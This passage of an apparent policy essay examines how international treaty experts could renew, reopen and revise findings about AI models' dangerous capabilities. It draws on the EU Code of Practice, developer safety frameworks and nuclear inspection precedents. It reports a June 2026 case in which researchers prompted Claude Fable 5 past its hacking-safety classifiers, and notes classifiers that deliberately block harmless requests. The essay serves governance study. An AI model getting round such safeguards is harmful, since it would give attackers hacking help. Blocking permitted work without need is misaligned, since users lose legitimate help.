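The third kind of trigger is an event, such as the publication of a method that raises scores. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers reassess released models when such methods appear, and that they look for new methods by watching public leaderboards for AI agents, GitHub, research preprints and social media.

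An event trigger is most useful if a new method sets it off before anyone has tried that method on the cleared model. Suppose a team showed in March that larger budgets greatly lengthened the time horizons of several similar models. The experts could then retest the January model in March instead of waiting until June for somebody else to do it.

The experts would also need to decide how large a gain should trigger a retest. One reasonable rule would compare the gain with the model's distance from the threshold. The 40-minute model's horizon would have to triple to reach the threshold, so a method that tripled the horizons of similar models would require a retest, and one that added 10% would not. Because gains vary considerably between models, the experts should probably set the trigger lower, perhaps at a doubling.

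Event triggers miss unpublished methods. A criminal group has no reason to announce a better scaffold, and a company may keep one as a trade secret. Triggers based on measured changes are easier to follow, but they miss a clever prompt that costs nothing. Scheduled renewal is therefore useful mainly for catching discoveries that the other triggers miss.

### What current rules require

The most detailed rules are in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that applies to the most advanced models. Before releasing such a model, a developer must give the European AI Office, which oversees these rules, a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable.

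The developer must then update the report "at least every six months" if the model is among its most capable on the market. The update must be based on a full risk assessment, although the developer can reuse earlier work that is still appropriate. The developer need not update the report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (roughly, what its set-up lets it do) have not changed, if a more capable model is less than a month from release, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

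The exception for unchanged models matters most here, because it could stop the six-month rule from catching the discoveries that an expiry date is meant to catch. Suppose the developer of the January model leaves it unchanged for six months while outsiders learn to get 4 hours out of it. The developer could argue that the model's capabilities have not changed, because the weights are the same and the ability was there all along. This argument becomes stronger the more clearly a method reveals an existing ability.

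The Code partly makes up for this with event triggers, which apply to any covered model the developer has released. A developer must update its report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". Examples include more inference compute, access to new tools, serious incidents involving the model or a similar one, and developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". A newly published elicitation method that is much better than earlier ones could fit that last example even if nobody had tried it on the model.

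This duty also covers what the developer knows privately, so a company that ran 50 million tokens in its own laboratory could not wait for outsiders to publish the same result. But the developer decides whether the grounds are serious enough, and it need only finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". The deadline is firmer when the developer deliberately changes the model, because it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change.

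Another provision that would work well in a treaty is that each report must list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If any of them occurs, that is a ground for an update. The January experts could have listed "attackers can afford more than 2.5 million tokens per task". Anyone checking the list would have seen that this condition already held.

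Anthropic relies more on a schedule. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from 8 July commits it to publishing a Risk Report "every 3-6 months". Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models and some that it uses only internally. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of an earlier version, describes the same interval and coverage.

Risk Reports therefore cover older models. They must give the evidence about each model's capabilities, including evaluation results, but the policy's section on these reports does not require new tests each time. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together. It also promises extra analyses between reports when it releases a significantly more capable model or uses a significantly riskier one internally. If a new elicitation method revealed more capability in an old model, the analysis would ordinarily wait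 for the next report.

OpenAI's framework sets no fixed interval for retesting. It treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and commits the company to watching for new techniques and reassessing its evaluations "as needed". The framework applies again to existing models when OpenAI significantly changes how it offers them, for example by allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights. OpenAI accepts the main reason for retesting but decides the timing itself.

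That text may change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices align with the EU Code and California's frontier AI law.

| Rule | Fixed interval | Models already released | Effect of a better method found by outsiders |
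|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, model reports | At least every six months | The developer's most capable models, with exceptions | An update, if the method materially undermines the earlier assessment |
| Anthropic, Risk Reports | Every 3 to 6 months | All publicly available models | Ordinarily none until the next report |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | None | Covered when the terms of use change significantly | Reassessment "as needed" |

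A fixed interval is easier to enforce than a promise to act when necessary, because anyone can check whether a report appeared by its due date. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, partly because vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment.

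According to the same review, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, although the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. This gives cautious company lawyers a reason to prefer "as needed" to "every six months" in the framework. If treaty negotiators want firm dates, they will probably have to write them into the treaty.

Companies can also easily change the intervals they set. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023. Revising the policy lets the company correct a bad rule quickly, but a government can't rely on a schedule the developer is free to rewrite.

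### The yearly conclusions of nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offers a precedent for findings that cover a limited period. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and each year the agency draws a conclusion about the previous calendar year for every state with a safeguards agreement in force. If the agency reaches a less favourable conclusion the next year, it doesn't have to revise the earlier one.

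A capability finding could work the same way. The experts might conclude that, using the methods they list, they found no two-hour ability in a model during the first half of the year. The four-hour result would affect the next conclusion, without any argument about *res judicata*. The developer could still cite the first conclusion to defend its release in February.

The IAEA's history also shows the limits of repeating the same checks. During the 1980s its inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it accounted for. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had also been running a secret weapons programme. More frequent checks of the declared material would not have uncovered it. In response, the agency's member states agreed in 1997 on a new kind of protocol that gives inspectors wider access and more information in the countries that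 accept it.

For states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, the International Atomic Energy Agency can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For most others, it can draw that conclusion only about the material they declared. This resembles the difference between showing that an AI model is below a capability threshold and not having shown that it is above it. The comparison also suggests that a treaty should let the experts change their methods at each renewal.

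### How long should a finding last?

If the main worry is that larger token budgets will become affordable, the experts can estimate how long a finding will hold. Let k be how many times larger the budget has to be, and r how many times cheaper tokens become each year. The larger budget will cost what the original one did after

months = 12 × log k / log r

In the two-hour example, the larger budget was 20 times the original. If prices fall 10-fold a year, what it bought will cost the original amount after about 16 months (12 × log 20 / log 10). If they fall 50-fold a year, this will take about 9 months. Both rates are illustrative assumptions.

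The model passes two hours at about 6 times the original budget, well short of 20 times, on the rough curve fitted to AISI's two estimates. At a 10-fold yearly fall, that takes about 10 months, so a finding set to expire after 16 months would be wrong for the last six.

How long a finding should last therefore depends on how close the model is to the threshold. The table shows how many months it would take before the same budget buys enough tokens to push a model's time horizon past two hours, if its horizon follows the same curve. The last column assumes that token prices fall much more slowly, halving each year.

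| Measured horizon | Extra budget needed | 10-fold fall a year | 50-fold fall a year | Price halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | 2 times | 4 months | 2 months | 12 months |
| 40 minutes | 6 times | 10 months | 6 months | 32 months |
| 20 minutes | 20 times | 16 months | 9 months | 52 months |

A six-month interval would be too long for the 80-minute model at either of the faster rates, and needlessly short for the 20-minute model if prices only halve. The curve is also a guess based on two points for one model on hacking tasks. The calculation would be meaningless for medical questions, where larger budgets barely helped.

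The faster rates have a more serious problem. Estimates of how quickly the price of a capability falls usually compare the cheapest model that reaches a certain score at one date with the cheapest that reaches it later. Much of the fall comes from new, smaller models that do the same work with less computing. The price of tokens from one particular checkpoint can change quite differently, because the developer might never cut it or might withdraw the model.

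A fast fall in the price of a capability is therefore a poor reason to keep retesting an old model. If a two-hour attack becomes cheap because a new model can do it, that model needs its own finding. The slower rate may be more accurate for a single checkpoint with public weights, since anyone can run it on better hardware as that becomes available.

The experts could avoid forecasting prices by stating in the finding that it lapses when tokens for this checkpoint cost a sixth of today's price. Anyone could then check published price lists to see whether it had lapsed. They would still need to set a calendar date as well, because token prices don't reflect new scaffolds. Goemans and colleagues likewise consider gains from more computing easier to forecast than gains from new systems built around a model.

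The calculation assumes that the original budget was the most the relevant attackers could afford, which was not true of the January test. The experts should first test at the budget attackers can afford now, then use prices to decide when to test again.

### Old models, public copies and retired models

The number of renewals grows with the number of cleared models. If the experts clear 20 models a year and renew each finding every six months, they will have 100 models and 200 renewals a year after five years. If developers retire each model after two years, the totals level off at 40 models and 80 renewals a year.

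The actual number of tests could be much higher. In a statement published with the safety chapter, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code say they expected its duties to cover only 5 to 15 developers. The law presumes that these duties apply to a model if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years. Testing 300 models twice a year would take 600 tests annually.

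The Code reduces the work by focusing it on the strongest models. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos describes a company that releases large, medium and small models together. If it shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the others, most of its effort can go into the largest. This is sensible for models of the same family, since the smaller ones are unlikely to do something the largest cannot do with the same help.

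The reasoning is weaker for an old model that its developer has since surpassed. The strongest new model may be above the threshold and under strict controls, while the old one is still on sale under a clearance from two years ago. Findings about the new model do not help establish whether the old one is safe. The old model is also no longer among the developer's most capable, so the Code's six-month rule does not apply to it, and only an event would lead to an update. A treaty should therefore group an old model with a newer one only if the newer one tests below the threshold with current methods.

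Once a developer has published a model's weights, an expired finding could bind companies that host the model but not people with their own copies. These people may have fine-tuned thousands of versions, and no expert body could renew a finding for each. The experts could instead test the original model, including after fine-tuning it, and treat the result as a guide to what the versions might do. Testing is easier in one respect, because they do not need the developer's permission to run a public model.

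Retesting a model that its developer no longer controls serves mainly as a warning, so it makes sense to do it when a new elicitation method appears or the model becomes popular again. A fixed schedule is better suited to models that a developer still controls and can restrict.

Retired models need less attention if nobody can use them. The EU Code requires a developer to protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. A treaty could use similar end points. The finding would be dormant while the developer stored the weights without offering the model, and the developer would have to renew it before offering the model again. Deleting the weights would end the need for renewal. If someone stole the weights, the experts would have the same reason to test the model as if the developer had published them.

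### Keeping renewals from becoming a formality

Frequent deadlines can make tests worse. In the October 2024 entry of its public policy history, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It says the delay let its teams improve their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

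In the same entry, Anthropic acknowledged that some earlier evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. Still, if a well-funded developer testing its own models on a three-month schedule could miss basic techniques, a small treaty body with dozens of models to test would probably miss more.

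Developers also object to the burden. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, argues that six-monthly reports on a company's adherence to its own framework would divert safety engineers into "producing redundant documentation". The final EU Code requires these assessments every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. The objection is fair for reviews of company procedure, which may change little in half a year, but weaker for capability tests, because a much better elicitation method can appear in that time.

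Reviews of procedure can also give false reassurance. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year. It covers whether the company followed its main procedural commitments, but not "substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review while relying on a two-year-old estimate of what its model can do.

A renewal should have to include something that the previous test did not. The experts could list the main elicitation methods published since that test, state which ones they tried, and explain why they left out the others. They should also update the token budget. The EU Code sets a useful standard for depth. According to the Future of Life Institute, it requires elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected use. But the Code exempts the lighter checks that developers run between full assessments, and these checks can be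 simple automated tests.

Light checks are useful if they lead to deeper ones. OpenAI's framework combines automated tests, which OpenAI can run on every covered model, with "deep dives" such as expert attacks and laboratory studies. A treaty body could similarly begin each renewal with a short review of whether prices, tools or published methods had changed enough to matter for the model, and run a full retest only if they had.

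Suppose, using invented figures, that the review takes two working days and a full retest takes 30. With 100 models and two renewals a year, retesting every model at each renewal would take 6,000 days a year, or about 27 full-time staff. If every renewal instead began with a review, and one review in ten led to a retest, the total would be 1,000 days, or fewer than five staff. For comparison, the chairs of the EU Code wanted the AI Office's entire safety unit to grow to 100 people.

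The review is the weak point of this arrangement because an overworked official can easily tick "no change". The experts could guard against this by fully retesting a few models chosen at random each year, including some that had just passed the short review. If the retests often showed much higher scores, the reviews would be missing things, and the body should make the reviews stricter. The random sample would also begin to measure how often findings go out of date, which existing studies do not show.

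A treaty would also have to settle what happens if the experts miss the renewal date. If the finding lapsed automatically, a developer could face new restrictions because testers had a long queue. If it continued, the experts could extend every finding indefinitely by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise would keep the finding in force for a limited time, perhaps three months, but only if the developer had applied on time and given the testers the access they needed. After that, the treaty's precautions would apply until the experts finished the test.

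## Who could ask for reopening, on what proof, and with what effect?

In the two-hour example, an outside team got the 4-hour result in June, when the experts had no renewal due. That team would need somewhere to submit the result, and the experts would need to check whether it was real. Someone would then have to decide what to do about a model that customers had been using since February. No treaty body has handled such a case. The closest precedent is from the United States in June 2026, when the government forced a newly released model offline because of an outside report and lifted its restrictions 18 days later. The government had no settled procedure, and many of the later complaints were about that.

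### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous hacking help. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times. A source close to the company told Axios that officials did not object, which was the closest thing to a clearance in this case.

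Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards so that it helped them find software flaws. Amazon told the administration on the evening of 11 June, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

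Anthropic argued in its defence that much weaker models could do the same things. It found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. The report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including the small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had not exposed any of the abilities unique to Mythos. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary from the American law firm Spencer Fane.

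The government's account is less detailed and comes mostly from unnamed officials. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites one who said the government ran its own tests once it was clear that the problem needed attention. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed Amazon's findings before the administration acted. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He identified the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the part of the department that assesses models.

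One official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set.

Anthropic looked at the output that had got past its safeguards, while the officials seem to have been worried about the capabilities of the model behind them. If a weaker model can produce the same output, that output is no reason to restrict Fable 5. But one report might show only a small part of what a bypass can do, and Anthropic itself described the model behind these safeguards as better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts.

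Anthropic replied that it deliberately blocks many harmless requests as a margin of safety, and that this bypass unlocked only requests within that margin. Testers could check that claim by trying to extend the bypass to more dangerous requests. Anthropic's post reports no such attempt, and the officials gave no details of their tests. Anthropic also argued, in a statement quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop every developer from releasing new models. That objection is serious if any bypass is enough to take a model offline, since Anthropic thinks making a model fully immune to bypasses is probably impossible.

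Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the US official, CAISI and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate, and Anthropic made more. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic writes that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with the official's account, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were strong overall but wanted this gap closed.

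Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. The episode was about safeguards, since nobody disputed that the underlying model was very capable at hacking. But the officials and the company went through an outside report, a check, a restriction, a second round of tests and a reversal, and a treaty body would need to go through much the same stages to reopen a capability finding.

### Who may apply

Amazon did not need a formal channel. A source told Axios that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the report to the Treasury Secretary. A graduate student with the same report could not have done that, so a treaty should give less well-connected people a formal way to request reopening, though it need not give everyone the same rights.

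| Applicant | Reason to hear it | Main risk | Suggested right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state | It has its own testers and its own security at stake | It may want to burden a competitor | A reasoned answer to every request |
| The developer | It knows the model best | It will mostly report errors that favour it | The same, for findings in either direction |
| The expert body | It can act when nobody else has a reason to | It may be slow to admit a mistake | A minority of members can open a review |
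| An outside researcher | Many new methods come from outside | Weak claims could swamp the experts | Screening and a short reply, but no appeal |

The minority rule matters most for findings that the experts got wrong. If opening a review required a majority, the members who had signed the January clearance could block it. A third of the members seems a reasonable threshold, because a review only commits the body to looking again.

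The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that present "systemic risk", and the European Commission can designate a model as one of these. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 52*, the developer of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess it, but no earlier than six months after the designation. The request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". The Commission must take the request into account, but it can choose whether to reassess the model. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again.

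The International Court of Justice revises a judgment only on the basis of a fact that already existed when it ruled, whereas the EU requires reasons that have arisen since its decision. A new test method clearly qualifies under the EU's wording, but an old mistake might not. If a developer found out in June that leaked test questions had inflated its January score, it would have to argue that the reason arose when it made the discovery.

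The waiting periods could also add up. Suppose the Commission designates a model in January and the developer applies for reassessment in July. If the Commission takes four months to reassess the model and keeps the designation, the developer cannot apply again until the following May, 16 months after the designation. Paragraph 5 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, so the wait could be longer.

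Only the developer can ask for reopening, and only to have a designation lifted. The Commission can designate a model at any time, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. It must describe the facts and give its reasons. An outside researcher with a new method would therefore have to persuade the panel or the Commission to act.

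It makes sense to impose a waiting period on developers but not on alerts, because a delay in lifting a restriction costs money, while a delay in imposing one could allow an attack. For the same reason, a treaty body should not apply the six-month rule to states that report a danger. It could accept a repeat request at any time if the applicant names something that has changed since the last refusal, much as Texas courts do with repeated challenges to a conviction.

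### Showing a dangerous method without publishing it

Many elicitation methods, such as giving a model 50 million tokens, are harmless to publish, but it would be dangerous to publish a prompt that gets a model to help with a weapon or a bypass that attackers could use the same day. An applicant with a dangerous method needs to prove that it works without making it public.

The applicant could send the method to the experts through an encrypted channel, which the EU has provided for. A 2025 regulation, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), requires the AI Office to run a secure interface through which the panel can send, correct, withdraw and close its alerts. According to a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the interface should also carry the supporting evidence.

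About three of the experts, with no ties to the applicant or the developer, would then read the method and run it on an isolated computer. They should use tasks the applicant has never seen, which would expose a method that works only because somebody wrote the answers into it. The public notice could be short. It might state that a new prompting technique raised a named checkpoint's estimate from 40 minutes to 4 hours, and that three experts reproduced the result.

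The developer needs to know more than the public, because it can't fix or contest a finding without seeing the method behind it. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Officials say they had spent hours that day trying to persuade the company. Lutnick's letter cited the laws he was using but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report.

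Anthropic obtained Amazon's report and showed it privately to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the research, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. This kind of confidential review is quick and cheap. But Anthropic chose the reviewer, and a treaty body would do better to pick reviewers from its own list.

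Telling only the developer is not enough either. Anthropic has a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible bypasses for the company to review. This is a good way to get a flaw fixed, but it lets the company decide whether anyone else hears about it. A treaty could require the developer to send the experts, within a few days, any credible report that bears on a threshold.

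An intelligence service might refuse to reveal its method even to three experts. The experts could still treat its claim as a tip and look for the capability themselves, but they should not overturn a finding unless they can reproduce the result. They should try any secret method they are shown on the other models they have cleared, since a prompt that works on one model may well work on others.

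### The quick check

Before spending a month on a retest, the experts need to know whether the claim is credible, concerns the same weights and would change the finding if it held up. The applicant should do most of the work of answering those questions. Its file should name the checkpoint and include the full harness, the token budget, the transcripts and the result of the same method on a weaker model. It should also list every attempt, including failures, because a team that succeeded once in 50 tries has a much weaker case than one that succeeded four times out of five.

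The applicant should also test the ability the threshold describes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals by Scholefield, Martin and Barten, cites the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that can answer questions about biology can't necessarily help a non-expert make a weapon. A better score on a biology quiz would therefore be a poor reason to reopen a finding about weapons, even if the score is genuine.

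When several claims arrive at once, the experts need some way of ordering them. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and its four criteria could be adapted:

- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
- how many different offensive tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
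- how easily other people could find it.

The 4-hour result would score high on three of these criteria. It covers a range of hacking tasks, it takes money rather than skill, and anyone might think of raising the token limit. Its score on existing tools would depend on what other models could already do. That criterion makes sense for deciding how fast to patch a safeguard, but it suits a fixed threshold less well. If another model on the market can already manage 4-hour tasks, both models are over the treaty's threshold, and the experts should not give either one lower priority because of the other.

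Somebody must also decide what happens when the experts disagree about whether a claim deserves a retest. The EU requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to issue an alert, so an abstention counts as a vote against. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection that one state demands of another goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of the Convention's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The Convention's approach seems better for a claim that passes the three questions, because an unnecessary retest takes a few weeks of work. The EU's majority rule makes more sense for a step that could itself harm a developer's reputation.

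### Independent replication

Even an honest applicant may have been lucky. Suppose 20 teams each try a new scaffold on a model that is really just below the threshold, and each has a 5% chance of measuring it above the line by accident. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

That team is the one that will apply. If the experts repeat the test and run the same 5% risk of error, the chance that some team is wrong and the experts also confirm its result is

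1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.05)²⁰ ≈ 5%

One replication therefore removes most false alarms but also loses some real discoveries. If the retest detects a real ability 80% of the time, the experts will wrongly dismiss one true claim in five. If they ran a second retest after a failure and accepted the claim when either one confirmed it, they would miss only 4% of real abilities, but the chance of a false confirmation would rise to about 9%. That looks like a good trade for a threshold that guards against severe harm.

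These figures assume that the errors are independent. If the applicant and the experts use the same faulty grader, both will get the same wrong answer, and the second test will prove nothing. The experts should keep the elicitation method as the applicant described it and change everything else they can, including the tasks, the grader and the staff.

In June 2026, government testers checked whether the bypass worked and whether Anthropic's fixes closed it, if the officials' account is right. Anthropic separately tested whether weaker models could do the same. A treaty body should do both and report the results together, because neither is much use without the other.

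It is harder to decide who should lose if the retest is inconclusive. Scholefield and colleagues describe two positions among people who want stricter rules. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, and suggests designing tests that would unambiguously persuade them, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". For reopening, the answer could depend on the consequence being considered. An inconclusive retest should not be enough to penalise a developer, but it could justify keeping temporary precautions in place while the experts try a larger test.

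### Limits while the experts work

Interim limits apply from when a claim passes the quick check until the experts decide. They work best when they target the method in the claim. If a model reaches 4 hours only with a large token budget, the developer could cap the tokens each customer may use on a hacking task. If the method depends on fine-tuning, the developer could suspend its fine-tuning service. The developer should take the whole model offline only if nothing narrower would work.

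The American order did not fit the problem in this way. Amazon's technique worked for users of any nationality, but Lutnick's order depended on nationality, probably because of the law available to him. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, explains that Lutnick relied partly on rules against goods reaching the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm says those rules had never before been used to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. It also doubts that remote use of a model counts as an export, since the department had long advised companies that using software over the internet does not. If a treaty gave its experts a narrow power to impose interim limits, governments would not have to stretch a law written for another purpose.

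The controls were lifted more carefully. On 26 June, Lutnick let approved US organisations, including operators and defenders of critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again, while the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. A treaty body could likewise restore access to defenders first.

Interim limits also need an end date. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", and in his letter of 26 June he reserved the right to change its scope, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A better rule would end interim limits after, say, 30 days unless the experts renewed them in writing. The Fable 5 dispute would have fitted within that period. For most claims, the developer should have at least a day or two to respond before the limits begin. If an attack seemed imminent, the experts could hear the developer afterwards.

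### The decision

At the end, the experts would confirm the January finding, replace it or report that they could not tell, and they would publish their reasons. The American case shows why published reasons matter, because even the motive for the order is uncertain. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gave a second explanation for the order, but Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access in its talks about the bypass. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding. A developer can't tell from these accounts what it should do differently next time.

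The settlement's terms are not much clearer. DW, the German broadcaster, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic promised to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

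Article 93 of the EU AI Act offers a tidier way to end such a dispute. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer, and if the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. A treaty could borrow this procedure, but the declaration should cover only the elicitation methods that the experts tested. Otherwise, a settlement could block reopening when a later method reveals more capability.

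Treaty drafts suggest who might decide whether to reopen a finding. The fullest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting work towards superhuman AI. The draft proposes a coalition governed by an Executive Council, which would begin with only the United States and China because a small council can change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

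These limits apply to computing rather than ability, which avoids much of the problem of reopening. Inspectors can count the operations in a training run, and a new scaffold does not change the total. But a model's abilities can still grow after training, and the draft would let people keep using today's models. Scher and colleagues would allow the coalition to lower its limits later, partly because models trained with a given amount of computing keep getting better. A lower training limit would not by itself restrict models that have already been trained.

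Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would leave more to expert judgement. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a computing threshold, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would be making something very like capability findings, and would soon have to deal with results from later elicitation.

Most of the proposals they review provide for revising thresholds. Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review theirs, while Heim and Koessler argue for revision as often as every couple of months. Revising a threshold, say from two hours to one, changes the rule for every model, while revising a finding, say from 40 minutes to 4 hours, corrects a claim about one model. A treaty should keep the two decisions separate, because if the same council controlled both, a government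 whose leading company had just crossed the threshold could press for a higher one instead of accepting the result.

If both powers on the council had to agree before the experts could reopen a finding, each could use its veto to protect its own companies' models. The experts should therefore be able to open a review and publish the result without the council's approval. The council could still decide which longer-term measures follow, but if it overruled a published finding, it would have to do so publicly.

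### Conduct in good faith

Suppose the experts confirm the 4-hour result in July, and the developer has been selling the model since February, relying on their clearance. New duties should start when the developer receives notice of the claim or of any interim limits, and the treaty should not punish it for the months before.

That protection has to depend on good faith, which the treaty should define as giving the experts every relevant test result the developer had, keeping to any conditions in the finding, and passing on later reports that cast doubt on it. A developer that privately measured 4 hours in January and kept quiet would lose the protection. Because the offence would be concealment, the experts would need to show only that the developer had the result, and would not have to settle whether the model's ability was revealed or added.

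The American reversal shows that a body can change course without condemning its earlier decision. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as basing the withdrawal on an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. He did not concede that the order of 12 June had been a mistake, and he did not need to, because Anthropic had since added a classifier. The experts in the two-hour example could likewise issue a new finding that applies from July and keep the January one as a record of what they knew then. They should still explain publicly what they missed, because other evaluators may be making the same mistake, but this need not expose the developer to penalties.

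Reopening a finding can also affect the model's customers, who are easy to overlook. Spencer Fane notes that the government imposed and lifted its controls through letters to one company, without notifying the businesses that depended on the models. One customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. A treaty could allow a short transition for uses unrelated to the threshold. For example, a hospital that uses the model to summarise records does not need a 50-million-token hacking run, and could keep working under a token cap.

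If the experts restrict a model for a month and the claim then fails, the developer has lost a month of sales for nothing. Full compensation would be fair to the developer, but it would make a small testing body afraid to act on any doubtful claim. Paying the developer's costs in the retest and clearing the model promptly and publicly seems a workable compromise. An applicant that invented its evidence should pay much more.

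### Weights that nobody can recall

The EU's measures include asking a developer to withdraw or recall a model. If the developer has published the weights, a recall relies on the people who downloaded them to delete their copies, though new duties could still stop the developer and the main download sites from distributing more.

A reversal then serves mainly as a warning, but if the experts announce that a free model can carry out 4-hour intrusions, attackers also learn which model to use. The experts could first inform governments, critical infrastructure operators and maintainers of widely used software, then publish the finding a few weeks later. Defenders could use that time to run the same model, at the same budget, against their own systems. Many could afford this at AISI's costs.

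Little can be done once a model's weights are published, so the treaty's most valuable interim limit would apply before publication. Once a claim has passed the quick check, the developer should not publish the weights until the experts have decided. An unfounded claim would delay publication by some weeks. A developer that had already published in good faith would owe no penalty and could do little more than help with the warning.
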